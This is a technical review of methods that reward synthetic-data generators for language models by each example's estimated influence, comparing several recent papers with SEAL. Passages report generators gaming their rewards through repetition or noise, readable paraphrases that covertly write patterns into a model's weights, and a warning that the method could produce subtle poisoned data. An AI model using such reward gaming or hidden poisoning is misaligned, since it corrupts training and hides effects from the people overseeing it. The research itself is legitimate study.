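SOAR differs from SEAL in its fixed student, larger tests, update rule, single prompt and amount of tuning, so its success can't be credited to any one of them. A cleaner comparison would run RLOO on SEAL's own task with a separate, frozen learner, then repeat the run with shared weights and everything else unchanged. A full SOAR run has 3,200 inner loops, and that many of SEAL's would take about 26 hours on the two GPUs the MIT team used. If only the run with shared weights became unstable, the changing learner would be the likely cause. If both did, the next step would be to change the small, noisy tests.

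## Rewarding each training example by its estimated influence

SOAR gives all 64 practice problems in a set the same reward, whether or not each one helped. Three papers from 2026 keep the policy gradient but change the reward. Two estimate each training example's influence, meaning how much it contributed to the learner's later performance. The third still uses one reward per batch, but computes it from a learner that never restarts.

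### From one reward per dataset to one per example

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, start from the dataset as a whole. A generator writes a dataset $D$ of $n$ texts, a learner trains on it, and a metric $\Phi$ scores the trained learner. The generator should maximize

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p_\theta}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\big],$$

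where $\mathcal{A}(D)$ stands for the learner's weights after training. The basic policy gradient for this objective is

$$\nabla_\theta F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D)) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)\Big].$$

The same score multiplies the gradient of every text. In a dataset of 1,000 texts, the effect of any one text is hard to distinguish from the effects of the other 999. Computing each score also requires a full training run.

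An exact reward for each text does exist. Let $D_{-i}$ be the dataset without text $x_i$. If the generator writes its texts independently, the score of a learner trained on $D_{-i}$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, so it can serve as the baseline for that text:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D)) - \Phi(\mathcal{A}(D_{-i}))\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)\Big].$$

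Each text now earns the difference that it made. But 1,000 texts would require 1,001 training runs.

Thrush and colleagues use a slope in place of this difference. They multiply each text's training loss by a weight $w_i$ and set all the weights to one, which leaves training unchanged. The reward is

$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Phi(\mathcal{A}(w, D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}.$$

A text's influence is the rate at which the final score would change if training gave the text slightly more weight. One training run, followed by a backward pass through the whole run, gives the influence of every text.

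The paper's own derivation keeps the sampled dataset fixed and represents a change in the generator by reweighting the texts, so a text that becomes 10% more probable gets a weight of 1.1. The gradient of this reweighted objective, $F'$, is exactly the policy gradient with $r_i$ as the reward and no leave-one-out baseline. Reweighting and resampling give the learner the same average update but different random variation. If a text becomes twice as probable, resampling includes it about twice as often, which doubles its contribution to the average squared gradient, while reweighting gives it a weight of two, which quadruples that contribution.

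The paper proves that the two gradients nearly agree under certain conditions:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta F - \nabla_\theta F'\big\| = O\big(\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learner's learning rate, $B$ its batch size and $T$ its number of training steps. The bound is tight when the batches are large and the learner doesn't move far. The proof also assumes a smooth, convex loss and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Language models don't have convex losses and usually train with Adam, so the theorem makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works on them.

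### Three texts, one of them false

Suppose the generator writes three texts about the Ansel Bridge. Text A says that people once crossed the river by ferry, text B says that the toll ended in 1958, and text C falsely says that it ended in 1985. Suppose also that the learner has only two weights, one for the ferry and one for the toll date. Both start at 0 and should be 1. The metric is minus half the sum of the squared errors, so it starts at −1.

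In one training step on all three texts, A moves the first weight by 0.2, B moves the second by 0.1, and C moves the second by −0.2. The weights end at 0.2 and −0.1, and the metric rises by 0.075 to −0.925. A reward for the whole dataset would credit each text, including the false one, with the full gain.

At the new weights, the metric's slope is 0.8 for the first weight and 1.1 for the second. A text's influence is the product of these slopes and the movement it caused in the weights. The table compares each text's influence with the exact difference from leaving that text out, and lists the advantages GRPO would compute if the three texts formed a group.

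| Text | Reward for the whole dataset | Influence | Exact difference | GRPO advantage from influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ferry | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| B, toll until 1958 | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.115 | 0.55 |
| C, toll until 1985 | 0.075 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −1.40 |

Influence identifies the harmful text and is within 0.02 of the exact difference for all three texts. The estimate would be much less accurate if training moved the learner further. With a step ten times as large, the first weight would overshoot to 2. Text A would then have an influence of −2, although leaving it out would not change the score.

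### Tracing the score back through training

For one step of SGD, the influence of a text is

$$r_i = -\eta\, \nabla\Phi(\phi_1)\cdot \nabla \ell(\phi_0, x_i),$$

where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the learner's weights before and after the step and $\ell$ is its training loss. The text has a positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that improves the metric. Classical estimates of influence rest on this comparison of two gradients.

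Longer training complicates the calculation, because a text used early changes the starting weights for every later step. Thrush and colleagues backpropagate through the whole training run, which requires second derivatives of the loss. They also account for how Adam scales each step.

In the experiments, generators trained on influences computed through Adam clearly outperformed those trained on influences computed through SGD, even though the theorem covers only SGD. Computing influence through several training steps generally gave better and steadier results than computing it through one.

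### What the generators learned to write

Thrush and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to paraphrase Wikipedia articles in up to 128 tokens and trained it by GRPO on four paraphrases per article. They deliberately chose odd metrics. In one run, the metric rewarded a particular pattern of increases and decreases in a 21-by-21 corner of GPT-2's output weights. After 200 updates, ordinary training on the paraphrases produced a scannable QR code in those weights.

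That run used 98,304 paraphrases per update, or 19.7 million in total. The researchers ran it once and did not test it on new articles during training. They tested a smaller version, with a 6-by-7 image of the number 67, on held-out articles. The first run of this smaller version came close to reproducing every pixel, and a second run, on a different sample of articles, reproduced them all.

Another experiment is closer to self-edits because it improved a language model on a benchmark. The metric was the learner's loss on short stories from LAMBADA, translated into German, Spanish, French or Italian. The prompt and the articles were in English. Each of the 120 updates used 1,024 paraphrases and one training step of the learner, another copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The researchers then trained fresh copies on 10 million tokens from each generator. The table gives these copies' perplexity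 on held-out stories, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text.

| Source of the training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| GRPO, one reward per dataset | 132.0 | 228.6 | 96.7 | 138.4 |
| GRPO, similarity to LAMBADA | 135.2 | 206.8 | 95.4 | 134.9 |
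| GRPO, language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| GRPO, influence through SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| GRPO, influence through Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real LAMBADA training examples | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The row with one reward per dataset is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same metric and nearly the same GRPO procedure. This method divided each update's texts among four training runs of the learner, so it had four rewards per update, while the influence method had 1,024. With one reward per dataset, the trained generator's data worked about as badly as the untrained generator's. The language classifier failed for another reason. It accepted a few repeated words as Spanish, so its Spanish generator ended up repeating them.

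Real LAMBADA examples worked best, and a trainer who has them doesn't need a generator. But the experiment shows how much information influence scores carry. The Spanish generator received only numerical rewards, yet it switched both language and genre. It also stopped paraphrasing the articles, which the metric did not reward. In a further test, the generator learned to write an arbitrary 32-character identifier. None of its early outputs contained the identifier, so keeping only complete copies would have left no examples to train on.

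These runs obtained rewards far faster than SEAL did. A language run's 120 updates took 120 learner steps, each followed by a backward pass, and produced 122,880 rewards. SEAL's 1,500 inner loops produced 500 averaged scores. But the methods aren't equivalent, because SEAL trains a 7-billion-parameter copy for many steps on each self-edit and measures the result directly.

### Influence scores for a teacher and a rubric writer

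In *Montessori-Instruct*, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) used influence to train a teacher model that generates data for a student model. They had the teacher write 10,000 instructions with answers. For each one, they trained the student for a single step and measured how much its loss on reference data fell. They then trained the teacher with DPO on pairs of instructions, one that lowered the loss and one that raised it, without recording the size of either change in the pairs.

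A Llama-3-8B student trained on the new teacher's data won 54.9% of length-adjusted comparisons against a student of the untrained teacher. After a second round, the win rate was 56.8%. A student trained on data from GPT-4o, a much stronger teacher, won 55.0%. Li and colleagues measured influence by taking the training step, so they didn't have to differentiate the metric. They still needed a smooth metric such as loss, because one step seldom changes which questions a model answers correctly.

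Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OptimSyn*, replaced the preference pairs with a clipped, group-relative policy gradient. Their generator is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a document and writes a rubric, a set of criteria for a good question about it. A frozen model with 235 billion parameters then writes one question and answer to fit the rubric. The learner, Qwen3-8B-Base, supplies the influence score:

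$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \phi_i),\, \Gamma(z, \phi_i)\big).$$

Here $z$ is the new question and answer, $z'$ is a validation example, $\phi_i$ is the learner's weights after epoch $i$ of a short warm-up, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. $\Gamma$ is the direction in which Adam would adjust the weights if the learner were trained on $z$. The cosine compares directions regardless of the gradients' lengths. Questions that fail simple format and safety checks get a reward of −0.1. Scoring a question requires gradient calculations but no inner loop that trains a learner on that question. Processing about 20,000 samples took ten hours on eight H200 GPUs, including running the large frozen model.

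On six medical benchmarks, training on OptimSyn's data raised the learner's average from 45.3% to 53.4%. Fan and colleagues also optimized the rubrics with three other rewards, all based on the apparent quality of the text. The best of these, a combination of four quality ratings, reached 50.1%. The validation gradients came from the test questions of MedQA, one of the six benchmarks. Excluding MedQA from the average reduces OptimSyn's lead over the quality ratings from 3.3 points to 2.7.

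The paper also reruns Montessori-Instruct with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The better version of Montessori-Instruct averaged 48.3%, and OptimSyn averaged 50.2%. OptimSyn scored lower than before, perhaps because it also used the smaller teacher. Its modest 1.9-point advantage can't be attributed to the policy gradient alone, because Montessori-Instruct trains the teacher, while OptimSyn leaves the teacher frozen and trains a model that instructs it.

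Fan and colleagues warn that policy gradient training can still be unstable and have high variance with influence rewards, especially when groups are small. They used five rubrics per document, the same as the number of self-edits SEAL used per passage, but found that groups of 10 and 15 earned higher rewards with less variation. Part of the difficulty is that the reward goes to the rubric, while the frozen model writes the question and can write a poor one from a good rubric.

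### A learner that never restarts

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiGen, which reduces the compute needed for the training run but does not divide the reward among examples. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Text scores low if it is random, and so has no structure to learn, or if it is so repetitive that the learner soon has nothing left to learn from it.

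The generator and the learner both start as copies of GPT-2. In each cycle, the generator writes 32 texts and the learner takes ten training steps on them. The reward is the resulting drop in the learner's loss on a buffer, which contains the new texts and a sample of older ones:

$$r_t = L_{\text{buffer}}(\phi_{t-1}) - L_{\text{buffer}}(\phi_t).$$

The generator then takes one REINFORCE step, with a moving average of past rewards as its baseline. All 32 texts receive the same reward. None of the learner's training is discarded between steps. Running 6,000 generator updates took about ten hours on four L40S GPUs.

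The learner therefore changes throughout, as it does in SEAL, yet Su and colleagues report low-variance gradients and a steadily rising reward. This is some evidence that a policy gradient can work with a changing learner. But EpiGen's learner has its own weights and changes slowly, at a learning rate of one millionth.

Training the generator helped only slightly. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the original GPT-2 averaged 73.9 after fine-tuning. Learners trained on EpiGen's texts before fine-tuning averaged 76.7, while those trained on a frozen generator's texts averaged 76.0. Standard deviations across three seeds were 0.3 and 0.2. Both learners also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, and EpiGen's learner declined slightly more.

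The generator exploited two alternative rewards that were meant to measure learning. When rewarded for text that was easy to predict, it repeated itself. In its output, 47% of four-token sequences had occurred earlier in the same text, compared with 3% in real text. A reward based only on the learner's progress on the current batch pushed the generator towards noise. The buffer prevented both failures, because a text got a high reward only if it helped the learner with other texts. Mixing real web text into the buffer also reduced the learner's losses on ordinary text.

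### Where influence could mislead a self-edit generator

SEAL's reward comes from GPT-4.1's grades of the updated model's answers, and these grades have no useful gradient. A trainer could instead use the updated model's loss on SQuAD's reference answers, but a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Fan and colleagues tested how well influence predicts accuracy by training models on random subsets of their data. A subset's average influence explained 57% of the variation in accuracy among subsets of 2,000 examples and 54% among subsets of 4,000. Influence is therefore a useful guide to accuracy, but it left almost half of the variation unexplained.

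Small tests are also a problem for influence estimates. When Fan and colleagues computed influence from 100 randomly chosen validation questions instead of all 1,273, the learner's average on the medical benchmarks was 46.7%, barely above its score before training. Choosing the 100 questions to cover a wide range of skills raised the average to 50.5%. SEAL's tests are far smaller, with about five questions per passage.

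Influence can also be misleading when lines are redundant. If ten lines of a self-edit state when the toll ended, the learner may know the date so well that giving any one line more weight changes almost nothing. All ten then have an influence near zero, although deleting them all would remove the fact. A reward based on influence would correctly discourage an eleventh copy but give the generator almost no credit for the first.

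The calculation also requires access to the learner's weights and gradients, which rules out commercial models available only through an API. Memory and computation limit how many training steps it can trace. Thrush and colleagues traced 96 steps in the small GPT-2 but only one in a model with a billion parameters. Under SEAL's settings, a model seven times larger trains for 160 steps on a list of 16 texts. A one-step estimate would be feasible, but nobody knows how well it would predict the effect of all 160.

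A generator can also satisfy the metric in ways that its trainer did not intend. When Thrush and colleagues rewarded paraphrases for reducing the overall size of GPT-2's output weights, the paraphrases degenerated into strings of unrelated words. The reward did not favor readable text, and the researchers had set the penalty for drift to zero. The effects of training may be harder to notice when the paraphrases stay readable. Those that wrote the number 67 into the weights still looked like ordinary, if clumsy, summaries, so reading a self-edit can't reveal everything that training on it will do. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the method to create subtle poisoned data.

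### Would filtering benefit as much?

Scoring each line by its estimated influence could keep the model from learning to imitate the false lines in a successful list. SEAL's inner loop already trains on each line separately, so the lines could be scored individually. In the bridge example, the filter could then delete text C, and the model would imitate only A and B. Reward-weighted SFT could also weight A and B by their influence, which would give them 59% and 41% of the training weight. GRPO could also make text C less likely.

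Lines in a list differ from separate paraphrases because the generator writes each line conditioned on the earlier ones. If a low-scoring first line leads to three useful ones, it deserves some of their credit. A policy gradient can reward each line for its own influence plus that of the lines after it. Filtered behavior cloning that deletes low-scoring lines would remove the first line and train the generator on a list it might not have been able to write without that line.

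None of the three 2026 papers reports training its generator by filtering on the same scores. Thrush and colleagues compared rewards under GRPO, and Su and colleagues did so under REINFORCE, so their results support particular rewards but do not show whether a policy gradient is the best way to use them. Fan and colleagues came closest by showing that high-influence subsets train a better learner, but they did not train the rubric writer to imitate the rubrics behind those subsets.

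The missing comparison would take little compute in the language experiment, because it could reuse the same 1,024 scores at every update. One generator would train on the scores with GRPO and another would imitate the paraphrases with the highest influence, both with fresh samples at each update. Even a strict filter would keep a useful number of paraphrases. The top 5% of a batch is 51 texts, about as many as SEAL's generator imitated in a whole round.
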